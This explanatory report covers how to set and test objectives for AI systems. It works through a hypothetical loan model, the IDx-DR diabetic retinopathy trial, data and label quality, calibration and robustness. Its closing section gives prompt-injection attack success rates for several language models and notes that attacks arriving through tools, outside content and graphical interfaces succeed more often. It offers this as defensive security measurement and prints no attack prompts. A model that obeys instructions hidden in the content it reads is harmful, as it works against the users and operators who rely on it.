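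Many evaluators average the scores and calculate the standard error by dividing the scores' standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. This gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues demonstrate an alternative called a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

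The method can also show why a score falls short of 100 per cent. A set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging logical arguments. The models tended to answer each table question consistently but did better on some than on others. They were more likely to change their answers to the logic questions when asked again. Someone writing an objective for a similar system may want to set a separate limit on inconsistency, since a user who asks only once gets whichever answer comes up.

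Repeated runs cost money, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (November 2026) proposes a statistical model whose estimates from five trials per task are close to those from 80. It also treats prompt templates as cases to sample, so that evaluators can estimate how much a prompt's wording changes the score. NIST has since moved on to broader guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about testing language models and agents. In August it announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework that teams can adapt to test a particular application and its effects in use (NIST, 2026).

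### Where the threshold comes from

The lender can use statistics to test whether its model catches more than 70 per cent of defaulters, but it needs another source for the 70 per cent threshold. For many products, the law sets such thresholds. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that US law limits how many kilowatt-hours a refrigerator of a given capacity may use in a year. Lawmakers have seldom set them for AI. New York City requires employers to have independent auditors check AI hiring tools for unequal effects on different groups, and to publish the results, but its law sets no threshold for compliance.

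The lender can set the threshold by working backwards from the harm it is prepared to tolerate. If it can tolerate 300 unflagged defaults in every 10,000 loans and expects 1,000 defaults, the model has to catch at least 700 of them, or 70 per cent. If a recession raises defaults to 1,500, the model has to catch at least 1,200, or 80 per cent. The threshold should therefore be stated with the default rate it assumes. This calculation covers only the lender's losses, and a limit on wrong flags would have to start from the harm a refusal does to an applicant.

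Human performance is another common benchmark. The lender could ask its loan officers to judge the same 4,000 past loans and require the model to do better. The comparison is fair only if the officers and the model have the same information about each loan. Beating people may be too low a standard where they do badly, particularly since the model would repeat its mistakes at every branch, not just in the applications one officer handles.

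If the model replaces an older scoring system, the older system's performance can serve as the minimum. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), a guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems, suggests this comparison for systems that replace existing approaches. But a lender that only requires the model to be no worse than the old system accepts the old system's faults.

A threshold can also follow the state of the art. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, uses that term for what people in a field currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. Such a threshold rises over time, so it needs a review date. It can still be too low if the whole field performs poorly.

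Consultation can help to choose among these figures. ISO/IEC recommends that developers settle a classifier's final cut-off with the business users. For the loan model, those users are the lender's staff. Applicants would probably weigh a wrong refusal more heavily than the staff do, but the lender will find that out only if it asks them.

### Who should set it

The draft standard requires European providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it does not specify acceptable levels. It treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and has separate processes for setting criteria for each remaining risk and for the overall remaining risk. CEN submitted the draft to its national members for comment in May 2026, so the wording may change.

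Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a general standard could not set useful thresholds, because AI is usually one component of a larger system and the damage an error does depends on the people and procedures around the AI. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable when a model moderates online comments would be unacceptable when it supports a medical diagnosis.

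One proposal has two layers. General standards would define families of tests, the records that providers must keep and where a sector can insert its own figures. Sector profiles would supply those figures. A profile for hospital triage might set a minimum true positive rate for a stated range of base rates, and require the model's confidence estimates to be accurate for specified demographic groups. A rail profile could use the same tests with different thresholds. Laboratories could then reuse their tools, and authorities could compare products.

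The argument for leaving thresholds to developers also starts from the differences between systems. ISO/IEC gives no exact measurements or thresholds in its guide because they vary with the nature of each system. A profile for lending, for example, could cover both a €500 overdraft and a 30-year mortgage, and a single minimum would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The developer knows the intended use best and can change a threshold faster than a standards committee can. Developers may also stop improving their systems once they meet a published minimum.

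The weakness of this argument is that the developer benefits from a low threshold, just as it benefits from choosing a metric on which its model does well. Sector profiles are more useful where many products carry the same risk and there is good data on how much error people can tolerate. Where nobody knows a defensible threshold yet, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require staged release, in which the provider gradually exposes more people to the system and watches for early signs of harm. Somebody still has to decide what would stop the next stage.

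In a third arrangement, the developer proposes the thresholds and an outside authority examines them before the test. Medical regulators have worked this way for years, and one of their AI cases is public in unusual detail.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of US patients have their eyes examined as often as recommended. The company IDx built a system, IDx-DR, that examines two photographs of each eye and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. IDx designed it for ordinary clinics, with no specialist checking the photographs.

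Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system between January and July 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, advised on the trial's endpoints and statistics, and IDx paid for the trial. The two main metrics were sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly clears).

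Under the plan, the trial would succeed only if it ruled out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent, each with one-sided confidence of 97.5 per cent. The plan also stated that the team hoped to demonstrate a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 82.5 per cent. The statisticians used the gap between these figures to calculate that they needed 149 patients with the disease and 682 without it to give a system that performed as hoped at least an 85 per cent chance of passing.

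The team recruited 900 people with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes with a different camera, and three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the system's results. An outside company locked the software and held the images and results so IDx could not access them until the trial ended.

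Too few of the early recruits were likely to have the disease, so partway through the trial, recruitment began to target patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. The protocol had allowed for this, and the statistician who made the switch did not know the system's results. The planned analysis corrected specificity for the change.

Of the patients, 819 had both a result from the system and a grade from the readers. The system identified 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the other 621. The table gives the estimates from the planned analysis.

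| | Had to rule out rates below | Hoped-for rate | Result | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Both lower bounds are above the floors, so the trial succeeded by its own rule. Abràmoff and colleagues also report that the system exceeded 85 per cent sensitivity, and the FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, lists 85 and 82.5 per cent as the performance thresholds. The estimate of 87.2 per cent is above 85, but its lower bound is not. The trial is therefore strong evidence that sensitivity is above 75 per cent but much weaker evidence that it is above 85. If the decision rule had required the lower bound to exceed 85, the system would have failed on the same data.

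Missing results are a common reason that trials overstate how well a product works, and the main analysis left out 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. Forty of them had no completed grade from the readers. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the worst case, that the system was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7 per cent with a lower bound of 76.7, still above the floor. The system gave no result for the other 33 because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would put the observed sensitivity at 173 of 208, or 83 per cent. Leaving them out is defensible because the FDA, in its conditions, tells clinics to retest or refer anyone who gets no result, but this relies on clinics doing so.

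A nearly identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to their study's stricter reference images and more realistic mix of patients. Laboratory results alone would have overstated the sensitivity of IDx's system in clinics, so an objective has to state the conditions of use.

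For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly had average sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 per cent by the same grading scale. The floor of 75 per cent is just above the best of these. No specialists examined the patients in this trial, so the figures come from different groups of patients.

The analysis found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on either metric, but with only 198 diseased patients, it could have missed sizeable differences in small groups. The trial also measured only whether the system found the disease, not whether fewer patients lost their sight. This is usual for AI devices. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports on a study that found evaluations of patient outcomes for only three of more than 1,300 devices.

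### What regulators expect now

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed, in any field of medicine, to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. The decision also created a category, with its own rules, for similar devices. Their makers must report sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values (including precision), with a confidence interval for each, and test under the conditions in which clinics will use the device. They must justify treating several samples from one patient as independent. They must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. In IDx's study of this variation, with 24 participants and 240 sets of images, the results agreed 99.6 per cent of the time.

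The rules set no minimum for any of these metrics. AEYE-DS, a competing system that the FDA cleared in 2022, had to show sensitivity above 82 per cent and specificity above 87 per cent, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. It scored about 93 and 91 per cent in a trial of 531 people. The two products had different thresholds for the same disease, which suggests that even a narrow sector profile would have had to choose between reasonable figures. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists equivalence to the previous version as the acceptance criterion for a 2022 update of IDx-DR, which the maker tested on data from the 2017 trial instead of recruiting new patients.

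Public registration makes it harder to change an objective quietly. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial of a newer system from the same maker, now called Digital Diagnostics. The trial's endpoints and statistical tests went onto a public register on 29 March 2023, after enrolment had begun on 3 March but before most of the trial had taken place.

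The FDA's broader advice, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a non-binding draft. It covers what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage risk over a device's life. The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains that the agency expects objective evidence that a device performs predictably and reliably for its intended use, and a strategy for noticing when performance changes. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency has made the final version a top priority for its 2027 fiscal year.

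The FDA has not yet decided how to test medical devices based on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on evaluating them before and after they reach the market. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether some devices should have to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks, much as clinicians do.

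## Which objectives suit planning and data preparation?

IDx could test its system in clinics because the system already existed. The lender has no model during planning and design, and only loan records during data collection and preparation, so it can't measure a false positive rate in either phase. In planning, it can check the quality of its own decisions and documents, so most planning objectives are process objectives. Once it has the records, it can also measure the data.

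### Impact assessment

An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system could affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to carry one out, and ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains when to do it and what to record. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance rather than requirements, so it sets no pass mark.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems, including lenders that score creditworthiness, to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Lenders will have to use an official template and notify the authorities of the results. The draft template is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

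"The team shall complete an impact assessment" is an easy objective to check, but a vague assessment would meet it. Grading the risks makes the assessment's content easier to challenge. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero wrote for the Commission's research-ethics team. Assessors grade the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. For each grade, they weigh the probability and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed and how hard the harm would be to remedy. They don't average the grades, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a very high risk of discrimination. Mantelero's note advises applicants for EU research money and is not official guidance, though its annex lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect people's rights. The lender could adopt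 the scale and require that the risk to every right be medium or lower once the planned safeguards are in place.

The table gives a weak and a stronger check for each of five planning objectives.

| Planning objective | Check of completion | Check of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the impact | Someone has signed the assessment | A second assessor, working alone, arrives at similar grades |
| Link each hazard to a later test | Every hazard has a test beside it | The test would fail if the hazard occurred |
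| Name owners | Every hazard has a name beside it | The owner knows what would justify stopping the project and has the power to stop it |
| Consult affected groups | The meetings took place | Participants confirm the record, and every concern has a written answer |
| State when not to build | The plan contains a condition | A reviewer can describe a realistic finding that would trigger it |

### Looking for missed hazards

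*A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, begins the lifecycle with risk analysis, which produces a register of the risks the team has found. The register is most useful for later phases if every entry leads to a test that could reveal the risk. Suppose the lender lists the hazard that loan officers will treat every flag as a refusal, and links it to an accuracy test on past loans. That test could not reveal the hazard, because no loan officer takes part in it. A trial in which officers decide on sample applications with and without flags could reveal it.

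A complete register can still omit the worst hazard. To look for omissions, an independent reviewer can compile a second list without seeing the first. If the developers find 12 hazards, the reviewer finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the developers have found 80 per cent of the reviewer's hazards. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

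total ≈ (developers' hazards × reviewer's hazards) / hazards on both lists = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two lists together contain 14 different hazards, so about one is probably still missing. This estimate is crude because the numbers are so small. It also assumes that the lists are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Two bankers may both think of fraud and both overlook a borrower who can't use the online form. Their lists would then overlap heavily, and the estimate would be too low. A debt adviser would be a better reviewer than another banker.

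*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller form of independent review. Outside assessors interview everyone from managers to affected people, then use a rubric to grade the process and its results at each stage. The researchers tried the method on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method finds problems specific to each system. However, they ran both trials themselves and did not try to show that a better process causes better outcomes.

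### Owners, consultation and a reason to stop

Accountability is hard to measure as a general quality, but the lender can check who is responsible for what. Kim and colleagues use a matrix that sets out each person's level of responsibility at each stage. Similarly, for the most serious risks, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The code doesn't apply to the loan model, but the lender could divide responsibility the same way, with the board overseeing, the head of credit risk owning the risk, compliance staff monitoring it, and internal auditors checking the others.

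The code also requires companies to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. This matters because a named owner without the authority to delay a release mainly serves as someone to blame. The records should show what the owner knew and decided at the time, including any warnings they overruled.

Consultation can also change nothing. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) summarizes a guide to rights assessments by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide recommends that affected people, or others who can speak for them, help judge how severe and how likely each harm is. For the lender, this means finding people it has refused, who have little reason to give it their time. A list of their concerns, with the lender's answer to each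 and the resulting change or reason for refusing one, would show whether the consultation had any effect better than a count of meetings, which would not show this at all.

The plan should also state what would make the lender abandon the project. For example, the lender could agree to stop if the model needs data that the lender cannot lawfully use, or if a simple published scoring rule already catches 70 per cent of defaulters and wrongly flags no more than 10 per cent of good borrowers. These conditions are better than "if the risks outweigh the benefits", which will rarely stop a project because the people who want the model will also be the ones weighing them. The lender should write the conditions before it has spent so much that it is reluctant to stop.

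### Measuring the data

Suppose people under 30 make up 20 per cent of the lender's applicants but received only 250 of its 10,000 past loans. Four simple metrics describe the dataset.

| Metric | Formula | Result for the loan data |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio | Group's share of the dataset / its share of the population of use | 2.5% / 20% = 0.125 for under-30s |
| Missing-value rate | Group's records without a value / all the group's records | Income: 50 / 250 = 20% for under-30s |
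| Label error rate | Wrong labels found / labels checked | 12 / 400 = 3% |
| Provenance rate | Records with a documented source and legal basis for this use / all records | 9,700 / 10,000 = 97% |

A coverage ratio of 1 means that a group is as common in the data as among the people on whom the lender will use the model. The comparison must include everyone who applies, not only those the lender accepts. A perfect ratio is little help if the dataset is small, because testing the two-point limit on the gap in wrong flags depends more on the number of young borrowers than on their share. With 1,000 good borrowers under 30 in the test, the standard error of the gap falls from about two points to one, and a model with no real gap would exceed the limit by chance only about one time in twenty. Good coverage makes the fairness test informative but does not ensure that the model passes it, partly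 because groups can differ in how often they default.

An overall average can also obscure how often values are missing in one group. If income is missing for 20 per cent of young borrowers and 250 of the 9,750 older ones, the rate for the whole dataset is only 3 per cent. Developers who fill the gaps with the average income of all borrowers will probably make many young borrowers look richer than they are.

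A label is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, here "defaulted" or "repaid". Even a low overall error rate can mean that many records with one label are wrong. If 3 per cent of 10,000 loans are mislabelled, and every error is a repaid loan recorded as a default, 300 of the 1,000 recorded defaults are wrong. Testers should therefore check a sample from each label and each group.

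Provenance means where data came from and how it has changed since. The provenance record includes consent if the lender relies on it, although European data protection law also allows other legal grounds. The 3 per cent of loans without documents may all come from one company that the lender bought, so the lender needs to examine the gaps as well as count them. An auditor can pick 50 records at random and trace each one to its source. Limits on what a finished model may reveal about individuals, such as privacy budgets, belong to the model-building phase.

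The lender has applicants' dates of birth on file, but it may not know their ethnicity, and European law restricts processing such data. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the Digital Omnibus extended the legal basis for certain processing meant to detect bias.

### Cohen's kappa

People often have to label data by reading records. Suppose two employees separately read the notes on 1,000 accounts with missed payments and decide whether the lender had agreed to pause payments, in which case the borrower had not defaulted. Each answers "no" for 900 accounts, and their answers match on 900.

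| | Second reader: pause | Second reader: no pause |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: pause | 50 | 50 |
| First reader: no pause | 50 | 850 |

Agreement of 90 per cent looks good, but two people who each answered "no" at random 90 per cent of the time would agree often as well. They would both say "no" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases and both say "yes" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, for a total of 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieve. With *p*ₒ for observed agreement and *p*ₑ for agreement expected by chance:

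κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score is low here because each reader finds only half the pauses that the other finds, as the table shows. If each reader had answered "yes" for half the accounts, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on how common each answer is, and a threshold from one dataset may not suit another. The lender should report the full table along with the score.

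Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the labels are right. If both annotators follow guidelines to look for the words "payment holiday", both will miss a note such as "agreed he can skip March". If branch staff never wrote down some pauses, no annotator can find them in the notes. Agreement is evidence that the annotators label consistently, but testing accuracy requires comparing their labels with information they did not use, such as signed agreements or borrowers' letters.

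### When the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in

Labels can also accurately record the wrong thing. The best-known case is the US health-care model that used cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 analysis in *Science* used records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The model did not use race as an input, and its scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

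The researchers then compared the health of patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for extra care. Around that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same level of health, Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year. In a simulation, the team replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally sick in both groups. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

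The choice of label accounted for much of the difference. When the team trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The original model's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. A new version that combined predictions of health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. These figures concern one model and one period. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

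Later work found a similar problem in expert labels. Pierson and colleagues (2021) studied why Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain. A model trained to predict patients' reported pain from the same kind of X-rays accounted for 43 per cent. Even if radiologists had agreed perfectly on the standard grades, they could still have missed causes of these patients' pain.

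The lender can check for such a problem before it trains a model. Among accounts that are three payments behind, it can compare how often staff recorded a default for each age group. If they did so for 80 per cent of young borrowers and 60 per cent of older ones, the label partly reflects how lenient staff were with each group. The lender's objective avoids this by counting missed payments directly. But repayment is an imperfect sign that a borrower could afford the loan, because some people repay by falling behind on rent. If the lender wants to know about affordability, it has to ask borrowers or find other data.

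### Standards for datasets

The ISO/IEC 5259 series is the main international standard on data quality for machine learning. Part 2 defines measures for characteristics such as completeness, balance and representativeness, and Part 4 describes a process for maintaining quality. Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026), a Chinese news report of 26 November, says that European bodies have adopted Part 4, which covers the collection, labelling and assessment of training data. A lender that follows Part 4 does not gain the presumption of conformity with the AI Act through this adoption alone.

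ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, has published 18 metrics for assessing data used in AI. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that tests of these metrics on real datasets uncovered privacy risks and gender bias.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their datasets for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate it. *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the standards bodies' role, points out that the Act leaves much of the technical detail to those bodies. prEN 18284, one of two drafts meant to supply that detail, defines metrics for the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of datasets, according to *Artificial Intelligence* from the German standards body DIN. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed the draft as under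 development in July.

The other draft, prEN 18283, concerns bias and opened for public comment in October. According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, it would require providers to identify groups at risk, justify a metric for each risk and set their tolerances before testing. The draft would also require tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommend tests of real-world outcomes. Providers would record their choices in a "bias profile" for the authorities. Napolitano objects that applicants would have no right to see this profile, so they would find it hard to contest a badly chosen tolerance.

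### Four objectives for the loan model

The lender could write two objectives for planning and two for data preparation. The thresholds are as invented as the lender.

| Phase and objective | The lender passes if | Owner and date | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: find the hazards and link each to an owner and a suitable test | An outside reviewer finds no severe hazard that the register lacks, the register covers at least 80% of the reviewer's list, and the reviewer accepts every link | Head of credit risk, 15 January 2027 | The team revises the register and a different reviewer checks it |
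| Planning: build only what the lender can test for young borrowers | It has located at least 1,000 repaid loans to under-30s that it can lawfully use and keep out of training | Chair of the board, 29 January 2027 | The board closes the project |
| Data: record inputs equally well for both age groups | No input is missing for more than 5% of either group | Data manager, 12 February 2027 | Staff collect the missing values or developers drop the input |
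| Data: make sure recorded defaults are real | In random samples of 200 recorded defaults from each age group, payment histories contradict no more than 12 per group | Head of internal audit, 19 February 2027 | Staff recheck every recorded default in that group |

The limit of 12 in the last row gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 10 per cent of a group's recorded defaults are wrong. Loans recorded as repaid would need a separate sample and a stricter limit. They outnumber defaults nine to one, so even a 1 per cent error rate among them would hide about 90 defaults.

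The lender has only 200 good borrowers under 30 in its records, so it would currently miss the second objective. It could look for more repayment records at a credit bureau or pool data with other lenders, if the law allows it. Otherwise the board would have to close the project before anyone trained a model.

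## Which objectives suit model building and testing before release?

Suppose a credit bureau supplies the missing repayment records and the board lets the project go ahead. The developers train candidate models, and testers can now measure how each one behaves. Validity, safety, security and privacy all have usable metrics in these phases. Fairness and explainability also need tests before release, but their metrics are harder to choose.

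### Error rates and calibration

The lender already requires a true positive rate above 70 per cent and a false positive rate of at most 12 per cent. Testers calculate both rates on held-out data, meaning loans that the developers did not use to build the model, because a model can score well on its training data by memorising the answers.

Error rates depend only on which side of the cut-off a borrower falls. The model's output is a probability of default, and the lender may also use it to set interest rates or to put money aside for losses. If the developers halved every prediction and the cut-off, the model would flag the same people and its error rates would not change, but a borrower with a 40 per cent chance of default would get a prediction of 20 per cent.

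Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match outcomes. For a model that predicts loan defaults, testers group loans by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each group with the share of loans that defaulted.

| Predicted probability | Loans | Average prediction | Defaulted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 6,000 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 5% to 25% | 2,400 | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
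| Above 25% (flagged) | 1,600 | 50% | 43.75% | 6.25 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of loans in each band:

0.6 × 0 + 0.24 × 2.5 + 0.16 × 6.25 = 1.6 percentage points

This figure is small mainly because most loans are in the first band, where the predictions are right. The model overstates the risk by more than six points for the people it flags. Wide bands can also hide errors, because predictions that are too high for some borrowers cancel out predictions that are too low for others. A model that predicted 10 per cent for everybody would have a calibration error of zero on these loans, even though it could not distinguish riskier borrowers from safer ones. Calibration therefore has to be used together with the error rates.

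A sample objective is "On the 2024 test loans, the expected calibration error must be at most 2 percentage points, and the gap must be at most 5 points in every band with 500 or more loans." The model in the table meets the first limit but not the second.

### Testing in a new setting

The easiest way to hold out data is to pick loans at random from the same years and branches as the training data. Testing on these loans estimates how the model would do if nothing changed. For a harder test, the developers can train on loans up to 2023 and leave the 2024 loans to the testers, or leave out a whole region. Suppose the true positive rate is 76 per cent on the random sample, 74 per cent on the 2024 loans and 62 per cent in the left-out region. The lender then has reasonable evidence for using the model where it already lends, but good reason not to use it in a new region.

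NIST warns that current AI systems do not transfer well outside the environment they were trained in, and asks teams to assess how far each measurement generalises to other contexts. IDx's system, for example, lost ten points of sensitivity between the laboratory and the clinic.

Past loans can't show how well the model performs on applicants the lender refused, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The lender could make small loans to a few of them, chosen at random, and see whether they repay, but it would have to accept some losses and wait two years for the answer.

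### Counting failures by hazard

The register from the planning phase links each hazard to a test, so testers can count failures separately for each one. They can then weight the counts by severity. With *w* for the weight of a hazard, *f* for its number of failures and *n* for the number of applications in the test:

weighted failure rate = (*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …) / *n*

The table compares two versions of the lender's system on 10,000 applications.

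| Hazard | Weight | Failures, version A | Failures, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly flags a good borrower | 1 | 900 | 850 |
| An applicant gets someone else's score | 50 | 2 | 12 |
| The system refuses a person who is refinancing to keep a home, before any loan officer sees the application | 100 | 1 | 6 |
| All failures | | 903 | 868 |
| Weighted total | | 1,100 | 2,050 |

Version B has a higher weighted failure rate than version A, at 0.205 per application against 0.110, because it makes grave errors more often. It would still score better on an ordinary average, since it has fewer failures overall. NIST likewise suggests looking beyond averages across test cases to pockets of failure that could have serious consequences.

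Somebody has to choose the weights, and no test can show that a lost home is 100 times as bad as a wrong flag. But the lender can check how much the choice affects the ranking. If the third weight stays at twice the second, version A ranks higher whenever a mixed-up score counts for more than 2.5 wrong flags. Few people would give a mixed-up score less weight than that, so the ranking is fairly safe here.

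A weighted total still lets a hundred fewer wrong flags offset one lost home, so severe hazards need their own limits. A random sample is a poor way to test those limits because it contains few relevant cases. If one application in 500 comes from someone refinancing to keep a home, the 10,000 applications include only 20 such people. Version A failed one of them, so its true failure rate for this group could be more than 20 per cent.

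Testers can instead write and run 300 realistic applications of this kind. If none fails, they can use the rule of three to estimate that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent of such cases, or one in 50,000 of all applications. A sample objective is "The system shall send all 300 of these test applications to a loan officer, attach no wrong score in 3,000 trials, and have a lower weighted failure rate than the scoring system it replaces."

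### Robustness to ordinary disturbances

Levene and colleagues describe robustness as high performance under a wide range of conditions, including unexpected or erroneous input. "A wide range" is too vague to test, so an objective has to list the conditions. For the loan model, testers might delete the income from 5 per cent of applications and, in another 1 per cent, enter monthly income where the form asks for yearly income.

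The lender can then compare the model's true positive rate with and without the disturbance. If it drops from 75 to 72 per cent, the model keeps 96 per cent of its original rate. The lender should also count how many applicants get a different decision. If the model missed 30 defaulters it had previously flagged and flagged 30 it had previously missed, the true positive rate would stay the same even though 60 decisions had changed. The lender could require that the rate fall by no more than three percentage points and that no more than 2 per cent of all decisions change. A model that meets this objective may still fail under a disturbance that nobody listed, such as a new form that changes the order of the questions.

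### Attack success depends on effort

Attackers deliberately look for the weakest point, so testing with random disturbances is a poor measure of security. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. For the loan model, the aim might be to remove a flag by changing entries the lender does not check.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and an 87 per cent chance in 100. A system that meets the objective "The attack success rate shall be below 2 per cent" could therefore be secure or very insecure, depending on how often an attacker can try. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5 per cent, the lender would need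 a rate of about 0.05 per cent per attempt.

Most published results that vary the number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's figures for Anthropic's model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100.

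If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The measured rates were lower, probably because some targets resist nearly every attempt while others fail early. Assuming independence can also underestimate the success rate, because an attacker may learn from each failure. Measuring success at the relevant number of attempts is therefore safer than calculating it from single attempts.

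An attack's success depends as much on the setting as on the attacker's effort. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without additional safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* described a similar pattern for an OpenAI model, which resisted direct attacks well but did worse when they arrived through tools and outside content.

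Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for the preceding Opus 4.8. By the rule of three, 129 scenarios without a successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3 per cent, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will do.

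Willison (2026) argues that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts. Statistically, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below 0.05 per cent per attempt, but only for attackers like those who had already tried.

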